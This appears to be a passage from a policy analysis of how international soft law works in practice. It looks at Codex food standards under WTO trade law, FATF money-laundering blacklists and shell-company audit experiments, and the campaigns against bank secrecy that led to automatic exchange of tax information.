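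Measurable limits and routine inspection are probably important reasons HACCP changed conduct faster, but the two cases also differ in other ways. A meat plant could often add a wash or a heat treatment to an existing production line, whereas a global bank had to connect systems from dozens of countries. Food makers also get frequent evidence of failure, because contaminated meat can make customers ill within days. A bank with poor risk data may notice little harm until the next crisis, when it is too late to start replacing its computer systems.

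## Does a link to binding law make guidance effective? Food standards and trade law

On 1 January 1995, the Codex guidelines on HACCP and thousands of other Codex texts gained legal weight without any change to their wording. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened that day, and its members took on a binding treaty that refers to Codex standards, though the standards themselves stayed voluntary. Food standards therefore offer a rare test of whether legal status matters. The test is imperfect because mad cow disease transformed European food politics in the same years.

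### Codex before the treaty

Codex committees of officials and industry representatives draft three kinds of text. Commodity standards define products such as canned peaches, residue limits cap the amount of pesticide or veterinary drug in a food, and codes of practice describe good methods. Before 1995, the Commission's approval of a text had no legal consequences. According to National Food Review, a US Department of Agriculture magazine, the Commission invited governments to adopt its standards but did not try to influence how they enforced them.

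A government could notify Codex that it accepted a standard in full, that it accepted it with deviations of its own choosing, or that it would merely let products meeting the standard circulate. Victor's *Risk Management and the World Trading System* counts these notices. With 163 commodity standards and 138 countries, 22,494 acceptances were possible, and by 1993 governments had given 2,734, or 12 per cent. Rich countries accepted slightly more than poor ones, but only 18 per cent of their acceptances were full, compared with 56 per cent in developing countries. Victor infers that rich countries already had detailed food rules and adjusted the international standard to fit them. If so, their acceptances are an almost pure example of the selection problem.

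Acceptances may understate how much governments used Codex, since a government can rely on a text without endorsing it, as many did with the OECD's tax guidelines. But under this system, governments had little reason to fight over the wording. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) describes the old Codex as a "gentleman's club" in which a country that disliked a draft would usually let it pass and then ignore it.

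### Three options under the SPS Agreement

The treaty is the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement. It covers rules that affect trade and protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as contaminated food and pests. Article 3 gives governments three options when an international standard exists. The table applies these options to an invented Codex limit of 1 milligram of a pesticide per kilogram of apples.

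| Option | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Conform to the standard (Article 3.2) | A limit of 1 mg, with everything else as Codex recommends | Presumed lawful, though a complainant can try to rebut this |
| Base the rule on the standard (Article 3.1) | A limit of 1 mg, but a different sampling method | No presumption, but a complainant has to make its case first |
| Aim for more protection (Article 3.3) | A limit of 0.1 mg | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it |

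Article 5 also requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment and to restrict trade no more than is necessary to achieve their chosen level of protection. They may not demand very different levels of protection in comparable situations if this amounts to disguised protectionism.

These duties mattered more than earlier trade rules because governments could enforce them. A country that lost a case under GATT could block the ruling, but in the WTO it cannot do so alone. Whether a government had accepted a Codex standard also stopped mattering. Victor explains that a standard counts in a WTO dispute once the Commission has approved it, even against a country that voted no. Codex abolished the acceptance procedure in 2005, as Suppan records.

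### The hormones dispute

Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to produce leaner meat at lower cost. The European Community, now the EU, banned the practice in the 1980s after several scandals over hormones in food, and also banned imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States challenged the ban under an older trade code, but the Europeans blocked the expert panel.

In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for five of the six hormones involved. European governments asked it to wait for a scientific conference they were holding later that year, and lost by 31 votes to 28. The Commission then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in a secret ballot that the United States had requested. The following year the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO.

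The first panel of judges ruled broadly in their favor in 1997. It treated "based on" and "conform to" as equivalent, so a rule offering more protection than Codex could not be based on it. It also found that no risk assessment supported the ban, and that the EU was inconsistent in banning hormones in cattle while allowing two growth-promoting additives in pig feed that posed similar risks.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the first of these findings in January 1998. It reasoned that, in ordinary language, a rule can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The negotiators had used the two phrases in neighbouring paragraphs, presumably on purpose. They had also described harmonisation as a future goal, whereas the panel's reading would have made Codex recommendations binding at once. The judges would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation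 without much clearer wording. They held that choosing a higher level of protection was a right in itself, not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. They also overturned the finding about pig feed, because the difference in treatment had not been shown to be a disguised restriction on trade.

The EU still lost because it had no adequate risk assessment. The Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between the assessment and the measure, a fairly permissive test. A government could rely on a minority of respected scientists or on another country's assessment, and it did not have to show a minimum level of risk. But some of the EU's studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly, and others showed that hormones could cause cancer but did not examine residues in meat. One expert estimated that treated meat would cause one case of breast cancer per million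 women, but the judges gave this little weight because he had not studied those residues. The EU was also allowed to consider the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones, but it had argued that misuse was a danger without ever assessing it.

Codex had no standard for the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, but the EU lost on that hormone too, again because it had no risk assessment. The binding duty to assess risks therefore decided the case, and the Codex limits were not necessary to this result. Codex's scientific advisers had more influence than its limits did, since two of the studies that found the other hormones safe came from the expert committee that recommends limits to Codex.

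The EU kept its ban. In 1999 the United States and Canada won permission to impose duties of 100 per cent on European exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The EU commissioned more research and in 2003 passed a new directive that banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, relying on a clause that allows temporary measures when the evidence is insufficient. The EU said it now complied, but the United States and Canada kept their duties in place. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a panel's findings against the new ban but could not complete its own analysis, according to InforMEA's summary of the ruling. The WTO never settled whether the revised ban was lawful. In 2009 the EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle and the United States began to lift its duties, while the ban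 stayed in place.

The law thus changed how the EU justified its policy, but not the policy. The new assessments probably did not influence the decision, since European governments had settled on a ban two decades earlier. This looks more like nominal adoption than real change, although the research may have affected which hormones the EU banned permanently.

The EU did comply in a smaller case. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while a Codex standard let sellers of related fish use the word if the label identified the type. Peru relied on the Codex text to challenge the EU under a companion treaty on technical barriers to trade, and won (FAO, 2002). The EU changed its labelling rule the next year. The ruling rested on the standard itself, and the EU gave up very little by complying. In the hormones dispute, it faced angry consumers and beef producers who had come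 to benefit from the ban, and it preferred to accept the trade penalties.

### Evidence on national rules

Few governments ever face a WTO case over food, but a link to binding law could still change their behaviour if they adjusted their rules to avoid a case. Victor cites research suggesting that some countries did remove questionable measures without a formal dispute. This effect is difficult to measure across countries, and *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?* notes that Codex's influence on national policy had not been closely examined.

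Even residue limits, which should be the easiest rules to compare because they are numbers, were hard to compare across systems. GAO's *International Food Safety*, published before the treaty, counted about 8,500 American pesticide limits and 3,300 from Codex. Even if every Codex limit had an American counterpart, more than 60 per cent of the American limits would have had no international limit to converge on. The two systems also defined pesticides and foods differently and treated carcinogens differently.

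The evidence since then is mixed. The EU's policy is to raise a pesticide limit to the Codex level if the Codex level is higher and EU scientists find it safe. This is good evidence of influence, because a Codex decision leads the EU to loosen a limit it had already set. Japan used Codex limits as its first reference when it introduced a comprehensive list of limits in 2006. But Japan and the EU also apply a very low default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram to many combinations of pesticide and food for which they have set no specific limit. May Yeung and colleagues, in *Declining International Cooperation on Pesticide Regulation* (2017), argued that limits were becoming less harmonised as more countries drew up their own lists.

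Another possible measure is the share of new food safety rules reported to the WTO that governments say follow an international standard. This measure is misleading because the SPS Agreement requires advance notice only of rules that differ substantially from an international standard or have none to follow. Suppose 60 of 100 new rules conform to Codex. If governments report all 40 that do not conform but only 15 that do, the conforming share will appear to be 27 per cent (15 of 55) instead of 60 per cent.

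In Codex's 2023 survey of its members, about 80 per cent of low- and middle-income respondents used Codex texts "a great deal" or "quite a bit" as a baseline for laws, policies and programmes, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey reveals feedback from members* (2024). More than 70 per cent of high-income respondents used them only "somewhat" or "very little". Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) reported the same division in the 2024 survey, which 134 members answered. High-income countries often treated the texts as secondary references, and respondents still listed the texts' voluntary nature among the barriers to using them.

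Rich importers use Codex standards least, even though they have the markets that exporters would sue to enter. This suggests that fear of litigation is not the main reason countries follow Codex. A simpler explanation is that a country with few toxicologists saves a great deal of work by adopting an international limit. Exporters in poorer countries also have reason to want rules that foreign buyers recognise.

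The surveys cannot settle the matter, since they have no baseline from before 1995 and rely on governments' descriptions of themselves. The pilot survey also contained 20 identical replies because the EU answered for some of its members, according to Food Safety News' *Mainly positive findings from first Codex survey* (2023). Only 46 respondents were high-income countries, so a single opinion may account for a large part of that group's results.

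Victor reached a similar conclusion four years after the treaty took effect. He found that international standards had "remarkably little impact" on national protection policies, except in countries with few rules, mostly developing ones, where the standards filled gaps and raised protection. He based this conclusion mainly on the treaty and its first three disputes, but the later surveys support it.

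### A harder place to reach agreement

Once Codex standards could be cited in a trade case, governments took more interest in writing them. Veggeland and Borgen studied the committee that sets Codex's general principles and accompanied the Norwegian delegation to the committee's 2001 meeting.

| Committee meeting | Countries | Delegates | Delegates from the Cairns Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 23 | 62 | 9 |
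| 1992 | 19 | 58 | 12 |
| 2000 | 54 | 193 | 46 |
| 2001 | 57 | 193 | 50 |

The Cairns Group is an alliance of farm exporters, including Australia, Brazil and Canada, that campaigns for freer trade. Its members had begun to coordinate their positions before Codex meetings, and they took the same sides there as in WTO negotiations.

Veggeland and Borgen counted 41 diplomats and officials from trade and finance ministries in 2001, about a fifth of those present, which does not support their claim that such officials had become the majority of delegates. If ten attended each of the earlier meetings, their share had been about a sixth, so most of the increase in their number came from the meetings getting bigger. The alliances are stronger evidence that trade policy had begun to influence the meetings.

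Ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, divided Codex for years. The United States, Canada and Brazil wanted an international limit, while the EU and China banned the drug. When Codex failed to agree in 2011, the Office of the US Trade Representative complained in a statement that political considerations had obstructed the science. In July 2012, Codex adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

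Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that a Codex limit would make it easier for exporters to challenge other countries' bans. The American delegation told its government in USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) that the session had affirmed the importance of science. The pig industry website 3tres3 (2012) reported that EU ministers regretted that Codex had set a world standard by a two-vote margin instead of by consensus.

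Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, expected ractopamine to set off another endless transatlantic trade dispute. The EU kept its ban on the drug, and no WTO ruling on the ban followed. Russia joined the WTO the month after the Codex vote, yet early in 2013 it stopped buying American beef and pork because of ractopamine. Taiwan did move towards the standard. Within three weeks of the Codex vote, its legislature voted to allow residues of the drug in beef. But its government had already announced that plan in March, under heavy American pressure, so the Codex vote probably made the change easier to defend at home but did not cause it.

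Conflict in Codex has sources other than the WTO link. The Commission voted down limits for the cattle hormones in 1991, before the WTO treaty took effect, although trade negotiators were by then planning to refer to Codex in it. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli showed in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that firms and countries also compete in private bodies that write product and accounting standards, because the losers have to pay to switch. Those that get information early and present a united position tend to win. The treaty made losing in Codex more serious, and governments responded by sending more people.

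### Risk analysis and the reform of food agencies

The hormones ruling depended on risk assessment, so Codex's guidance on how to assess risk might have mattered more than the limits it sets. Codex divides risk analysis into three parts. In risk assessment, scientists estimate how likely a hazard is to harm people and how badly. In risk management, officials decide what to do about it, and in risk communication both groups explain their work to the public and to each other. The two groups should work separately enough that officials cannot adjust the science to suit a decision they have already made.

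An expert meeting in March 1995 set out these ideas, and the Commission endorsed them in principle that summer, but agreeing on detailed principles took years. At the 2001 meeting, the United States and the Cairns Group wanted the principles to apply only to Codex's own work, while the EU wanted them to guide governments as well. The two sides also disagreed about whether the text should mention precaution, meaning action before the evidence is complete. Exporters feared that mentioning it would help the EU defend import bans. Codex adopted principles for its own use in 2003 and a version for governments in 2007.

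Many food agencies had reorganised before the guidance for governments came out in 2007. The EU created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks, and left decisions to the European Commission and national governments. Germany gave the two tasks to separate federal bodies the same year, and Japan set up an independent Food Safety Commission in 2003. The guidance could not have caused these changes, though its ideas had been circulating in Codex since 1995. Mad cow disease gave politicians a more urgent reason to reorganise. In 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. Germany and Japan reorganised after finding infected cattle of their own.

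The United States was the main source of the distinction between risk assessment and risk management, which its National Research Council drew in 1983, long before Codex did. But the council advised against putting the two in separate institutions, and American food regulators still do both. A country could therefore accept the principle without changing its agencies.

Codex probably contributed a shared vocabulary and a reason to write assessments down. Heilandt, in *Codex Alimentarius Commission*, calls the WTO's reference to Codex the most striking change in the commission's history and describes how the commission then built risk analysis into its work. Victor thought the treaty mainly affected how countries set their rules. He pointed out that better assessments could make national rules more diverse, since countries differ in their diets, their pests and the risks they tolerate. Measuring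 convergence in residue limits would miss this effect or even make it look like failure.

### What the legal link adds, and its price

Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that Codex standards deprive national regulators of their discretion even though they are not binding. The hormones case suggests that this claim is too strong for a market as large as the EU's, which kept its ban and could afford the cost. A small country that depends on one export market might have given in, perhaps before anyone filed a complaint. Concessions made that early would not appear in the record of disputes, so the cases that reach a ruling probably understate the pressure on weaker states.

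The link to binding law gives other governments the right to demand reasons. A country that departs from an international standard has to support its own rule with evidence, not just state a preference, and judges with expert advisers may examine that evidence in public. Peer reviewers can also ask for reasons, but they cannot authorise sanctions against a government that answers poorly.

This pressure falls mostly on rules stricter than the international standard. Exporters object to rules that keep their goods out, and a lax rule rarely does that. None of the three disputes Victor studied concerned a measure weaker than the international standard. He thought such a case was possible, because cheap local products can undercut imports made to a higher standard, but he expected few. Trade treaties are therefore a poor way to enforce a safety minimum, and an attempt to give AI guidance legal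 force through trade law would face the same difficulty. Litigation is also expensive, so a government will usually complain only when a large and well-organised industry is losing sales.

Guidance that governments follow because a court might rule against them also depends on that court working. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent a binding result by appealing, since the Appellate Body cannot hear the case. The EU, Canada and others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. If the threat of a ruling kept governments' food rules close to Codex standards, those rules should have begun to diverge from the standards since 2019, most clearly in trade with the United States.

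## Do blacklists produce real change? Money laundering and bank secrecy

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no court that could authorise sanctions. It lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and leaves banks and investors to react. The OECD and the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of the largest economies, used similar lists against bank secrecy laws, which let people hide money in foreign accounts from their own tax authority. Most listed governments passed the laws or signed the treaties needed to get off the list. Researchers later tested whether anything else had changed by posing as customers who wanted untraceable companies and tracking deposits in tax havens.

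### How the FATF reviews and lists countries

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The FATF's 40 recommendations ask governments to make it a crime, require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and make sure the police can find out who really owns a company. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations. Most belong to one of nine regional bodies rather than to the FATF itself, and these bodies review their members by the same method.

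Since 2013, each review has produced two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, assessors from other governments rate the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers and stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. A country that had a faultless law against money laundering but never prosecuted anyone could score well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

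Poor ratings of either kind can lead to a listing. According to the FATF (2022), its review group may take up a country with 20 or more unsatisfactory technical ratings, or one with low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix their problems and face closer monitoring. The black list is for the most serious cases, and the FATF can ask its members to apply countermeasures against a country on it, as it has with Iran and North Korea. A country must complete all or nearly all of its plan before it can come off a list. By April 2022 the FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process.

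### The gap between laws and results

In 2022 the FATF summarized the results of its reviews of 120 countries. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were satisfactory, meaning in the top two of four grades.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85 | 43 |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73 | 14 |
| All 120 countries | 76 | 21 |
| Ownership of companies and trusts, all countries | 52 | 9 |

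Technical compliance had been 36 per cent in 2012, so governments changed many laws in ten years. But 97 per cent of the countries had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other firms to prevent laundering, and only 10 per cent supervised those firms effectively. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to adopting laws.

The FATF also offered the more charitable explanation that results take longer than lawmaking. A parliament can pass a law in a few months, but a complicated laundering case may take years to investigate and try. Nearly two thirds of 59 sampled countries had finished a national risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and the FATF thought many had not had time to act on it. That timing is also consistent with governments writing risk assessments mainly because assessors were coming.

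The published gap between technical and effectiveness ratings partly reflects how the FATF keeps its records. It updated the technical ratings when countries reported new laws, but left the effectiveness ratings unchanged after the review. Suppose assessors visit a country in 2015 and find 50 per cent of its technical ratings and 20 per cent of its effectiveness ratings satisfactory. By 2020 it has passed new laws and begun to enforce them, and the true figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The published figures would be 80 and 20 per cent, a gap of 60 points when the true gap is 40. In practice, updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory technical ratings on the recommendation about assessing risk from about 50 to 75 per cent.

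Time and money help. FATF members are mostly rich or large economies, and 82 per cent of them were effective at understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19 per cent of other countries. But members still had an overall gap of 42 points between law and results. Lack of time is also a poor explanation for the 9 per cent on company ownership, because the FATF has had a recommendation on it since 2003.

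The fifth round of reviews should give better evidence. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, say it began in late 2025 and expect it to last nearly six years. This round puts more weight on effectiveness, and assessors will return to countries that have had a decade to enforce the laws they passed for the fourth round.

### New laws after a listing

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the strongest case that listing changes what governments do. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she tracked the spread of laws against terrorist financing, an issue the FATF added to its work after the attacks of September 2001. Governments then talked a great deal about the issue, but by 2009 only about 20 countries had a strong law against it. The FATF issued its first list under the current process in February 2010, and six years later more than 100 countries had such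 a law.

Almost all listed countries had passed a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Morse estimates that listing made a country eight times more likely to adopt one. Some important countries that the FATF did not list, such as Germany and Brazil, were among the slower ones.

The selection problem differs from the one with treaties because the FATF picks countries with the weakest controls, rather than those that were about to comply anyway. None of the countries it went on to list had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of never-listed countries, but the listed countries then overtook the rest. They had more room to improve, and a plan that set out which law to pass. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than the listing why the countries that had done least would suddenly move faster than Germany.

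Morse attributes the speed of compliance to banks. Regulators fine banks that deal carelessly with risky customers, but a bank in New York cannot easily judge the risk of a customer in Manila or Ankara. The FATF's list gives it a simple signal. The bank may delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them or stop doing business there. Banks in the listed country then lose money and press their own government to comply. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) called this market enforcement and reported that international banks had moved resources away from listed states. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important supporters of a new law. Countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as one would expect if banks were driving compliance.

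Turkey belonged to the FATF and stayed on the list for years. It changed its law only under another kind of pressure, when the other members threatened to suspend it.

### Do markets carry out the threat?

Evidence that listing hurts economies is much less consistent than evidence that it changes laws. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending fell by about 14 per cent, but that estimate used only ten of the 47 listed countries because the others lacked data on inflation, debt and similar influences. When the sample includes all 47, the estimated fall is between 2 and 3 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Banks can buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a list of countries, and the FATF's list is one of dozens they consult.

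Lagarda and Verastegui found larger effects by focusing on the dates on which the FATF published its decisions. Banks often expect a listing and adjust early, so a comparison of annual figures can miss the change. They used data on bank transactions and capital flows, and software that selected control variables from a large set of economic indicators. Grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

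Results in this field depend heavily on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing. On the available evidence, listing probably does some damage to countries that depend on foreign banks, but nobody has shown that it does so everywhere.

The threat of being listed can lead governments to change their laws even if listing does little economic damage. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and campaigners used the prospect of economic harm to press governments for reform, and how governments used it to weaken opposition to new laws. A finance minister who wants a law passed has no reason to question whether the harm is real. This would explain why laws changed so quickly and uniformly while the measured losses varied.

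None of these studies measures money laundering. Morse noted that terrorist attacks tend to be fewer and less deadly after a country passes a strong law, but cautioned that a government alarmed enough to pass the law was probably also taking other steps.

### Asking for an untraceable company

A shell company has no staff or products and exists mainly as a legal identity that can own property and hold bank accounts. Most have lawful uses, but if nobody recorded who really owns one, investigators who trace stolen money to it can go no further. Under the FATF's rules, authorities must therefore be able to identify the real owner. In practice, the firm that sets up the company usually has to ask its customer for proof of identity.

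In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails requested help setting up a company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo document, and as non-compliant if it asked for no documents at all. If a reply was unclear, they wrote again to ask about documents.

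In 48 per cent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for none at all. One provider had explained in reply to an earlier approach that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

The differences between countries were the opposite of what most people expected. If a fraction p of emails brings an offer that requires no papers, a customer has to contact 1/p firms on average to get one. The first column below gives the researchers' figures, and the second converts them back into percentages.

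| Location of firm | Firms a customer must contact | Emails that brought an offer without papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4.0% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8.3% |
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 12.8% |

Firms in the Cayman Islands, Jersey and the Bahamas never offered a company without identity documents. American firms often ignored the emails, but in a separate American sample, 41.5 per cent of those that replied wanted no documents, and only ten of 1,722 asked for certified ones. The United States had done more than any other country to spread the rules. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found significantly lower compliance in OECD countries than in developing ones in *Anonymous shell companies*, a version of the study covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

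The researchers assigned different emails to firms at random, so they could also test what firms reacted to. Mentioning the FATF's rule made no significant difference. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority, cut the share of emails that brought an offer with no request for documents from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. The share fell mainly because more firms did not reply, not because they began asking for documents. Firms outside the United States were no more careful with a government procurement consultant from a country known for corruption, although the FATF tells firms to look harder at such customers. They were more careful with a consultant who appeared to pose a terrorism risk.

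Because the researchers did not buy the companies, the experiment may have missed a few firms that would have asked for papers later. Some firms may also have stayed silent as a polite way of turning away a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most had probably never answered foreign strangers.

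The results can be read as support for blacklists as well as criticism of the FATF, because tax havens had been under the most pressure and their firms were the most compliant. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the experiment's results with a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 the havens had weaker laws than rich countries, but by 2015 most had stronger ones. Countries with stronger laws on paper in 2010 also tended to have more compliant firms. However, the laws accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in compliance, and the United States did far worse than expected from its laws.

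Pressure is a plausible reason for the havens' good record, but licensing probably matters too. Several countries that license and inspect the firms that sell companies had almost perfect records, while the United States did not license such firms. A small island with a few hundred of these firms can inspect them more easily than a large country where any lawyer can set up a company. Many developing countries also outperformed rich ones, which undermines the claim that poor compliance reflects a lack of money.

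The same team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Since the first round, governments had passed many ownership laws, and several had opened public registers of company owners. Offers without papers rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, and fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The firms were not the same as in the first round, so these small differences may not mean that practice got worse. But if enforcement were only lagging behind lawmaking, ten years should have brought some improvement. The registers did not check what owners told them (the British one accepted an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven), which may be why they did not help.

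### Bank secrecy: the campaign of 1998

For most of the twentieth century, bank secrecy laws in Switzerland and elsewhere let people hide money in foreign banks without a shell company. Rich countries tried three times to uncover these accounts, each time through non-binding international guidance or demands. The attempts differed in ways that help separate the effects of pressure from those of design.

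In 1998 the OECD published a report on harmful tax competition, which criticised countries that attracted foreign money with low taxes and secrecy. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, refused to endorse it. Two years later the OECD named 35 tax havens and threatened them with joint countermeasures. Caribbean and Pacific governments replied that the OECD was demanding reforms of small islands that it had not obtained from its own rich members. Jason Sharman, who also worked on the shell company experiment, argued in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) that this charge of hypocrisy was a major reason the campaign failed.

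The campaign also lost its most powerful supporter in May 2001, when the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, objected to any attempt to tell countries what their tax rates should be. The OECD dropped most of its demands and concentrated on getting havens to exchange information. Havens then promised to cooperate, many on condition that countries such as Switzerland did the same. By 2002 only seven were still on the OECD's list of uncooperative havens, but the others had left it mostly by making promises, and they signed few treaties over the next several years.

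### Twelve treaties

Governments returned to the subject during the financial crisis, when they needed money and American prosecutors had caught the Swiss bank UBS helping thousands of clients to evade tax. In April 2009 the G20's leaders declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over" and threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not cooperate. The OECD published new lists the same day. To reach the best category, a haven had to sign at least twelve treaties promising to exchange tax information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

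The rule was precise and easy to check, but it counted treaties with any partner. Thirteen havens could all have met it by signing only with each other. Each would have had twelve treaties, none of them with the countries whose residents were hiding money there. No haven signed only with other havens, but Monaco's first twelve partners included Andorra, the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and San Marino.

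Even a treaty with the right partner was of limited use, because it provided information only on request. A French tax inspector had to identify a suspect and explain why Swiss bank records would be relevant, so an inspector who had no idea that an account existed could not ask about it.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured what the treaties did to deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, collects quarterly figures on how much the residents of each country hold in the banks of each financial centre. The method compares pairs of countries before and after they sign a treaty. In simplified form, the model is

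log Dᵢⱼₜ = β × Tᵢⱼₜ + aᵢⱼ + bₜ + error,

where D is the deposits that residents of country i hold in haven j in quarter t, and T is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The term a allows for lasting differences between pairs, such as France's old ties to Switzerland, and b for events that affect all pairs at once, such as the crisis. What remains is β, the effect of the treaty. A negative β means that French deposits in Switzerland fell after the two countries signed, relative to deposits held by residents of countries without a Swiss treaty.

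Johannesen and Zucman estimated that a treaty reduced such deposits by a little over a tenth. According to the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, most tax evaders did nothing, and a minority moved deposits to havens that had no treaty with their country rather than bringing the money home. The least compliant havens gained at the expense of the others. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End of Banking Secrecy?* (2012) gives an example from France, which signed a new agreement with Switzerland in August 2009. A wealth manager for one of France's richest people was then recorded discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts and suggesting moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

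The deposit figures miss part of the hidden money and some of its movements because they record only the immediate owner of an account. If a French resident owns a Panamanian company with an account in Geneva, the figures show a Panamanian deposit. The main result is still persuasive because it compares many pairs of countries that signed treaties at different times. Johannesen and Zucman recommended that banks report foreign customers' accounts automatically, as an alternative to treaties under which countries share information on request.

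### Automatic exchange

The United States was already moving in that direction for its own taxpayers. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30 per cent of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends, and few international banks could afford that. More than 100 governments, including Switzerland and others that had defended bank secrecy for decades, eventually made agreements with the United States to let their banks comply.

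Other governments asked for the same treatment. In 2013, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain announced that they would exchange similar data among themselves, and the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the new international standard. EU law added to the pressure on Austria and Luxembourg, because a member state that gives a non-EU country wider cooperation on tax must offer it to other members too.

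The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 and recommended that governments adopt it. The standard is soft law, but countries put it into national law and exchange the data under binding agreements. Under the standard, banks must report the customer's name, address, tax number and date of birth, the account number and year-end balance, and income such as interest and dividends. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also report the people who control it. Banks send the data to their own tax authority, which passes them on in a common electronic format within nine months of the end of the year. About 50 jurisdictions made their first exchanges in 2017, and more than 100 now take part.

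Three studies estimate how automatic exchange of information affected deposits. Pierce O'Reilly, Kevin Parra Ramirez and Michael Stemmer, in a 2019 OECD paper, found that it reduced foreigners' deposits in financial centres with a history of secrecy by about 22 per cent. Sebastian Beer, Maria Coelho and Sébastien Leduc, in an IMF paper from the same year, estimated a 25 per cent fall and found no significant effect from exchange on request. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage, in the *Journal of Public Economics* (2020), measured only the first years of the new standard and found a smaller fall of a little more than a tenth.

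Casi and colleagues also found signs that money was moving to the United States, which had not joined. American agreements under FATCA promise some data in return, such as the interest that foreign individuals earn on bank accounts, but not their balances or the owners behind shell companies. A foreigner can therefore still hide money by setting up an American company and opening an American account in its name. In the shell company experiment, the American firms that set up such companies rarely asked for identity documents.

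Deposits are an imperfect measure of tax evasion. Owners may have moved their money into property, which the standard does not cover, or left it where it was and begun to declare it. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, from the EU Tax Observatory, suggests that many began to declare it. It estimates that households' offshore wealth is worth about 10 per cent of world GDP, as it was in 2013, but that only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, whereas most of it did before. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many owners declare their accounts, but if it is roughly right, studies of deposits understate how much automatic exchange reduced evasion.

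### Pressure, precision, observability or American law

| | OECD campaign, 1998 | G20 demand, 2009 | Common Reporting Standard, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What havens had to do** | Reform tax practices, later promise to share information | Sign at least twelve treaties | Send account data every year |
| **How tax authorities get data** | On request | On request | Automatically |
| **Main source of pressure** | OECD members, until the United States withdrew support | Threat of G20 sanctions | G20 and EU, after FATCA had forced banks to report to Washington |
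| **Estimated effect on deposits** | No comparable estimate | Small shift between havens | Fall of somewhat more than 10 to about 25 per cent in havens |

Pressure explains why tax havens acted at all. They made promises when the OECD threatened them in 2000 and signed hundreds of treaties when the G20 threatened them in 2009. But pressure cannot explain why the later standard worked better, because the intense pressure in 2009 brought back almost no hidden money.

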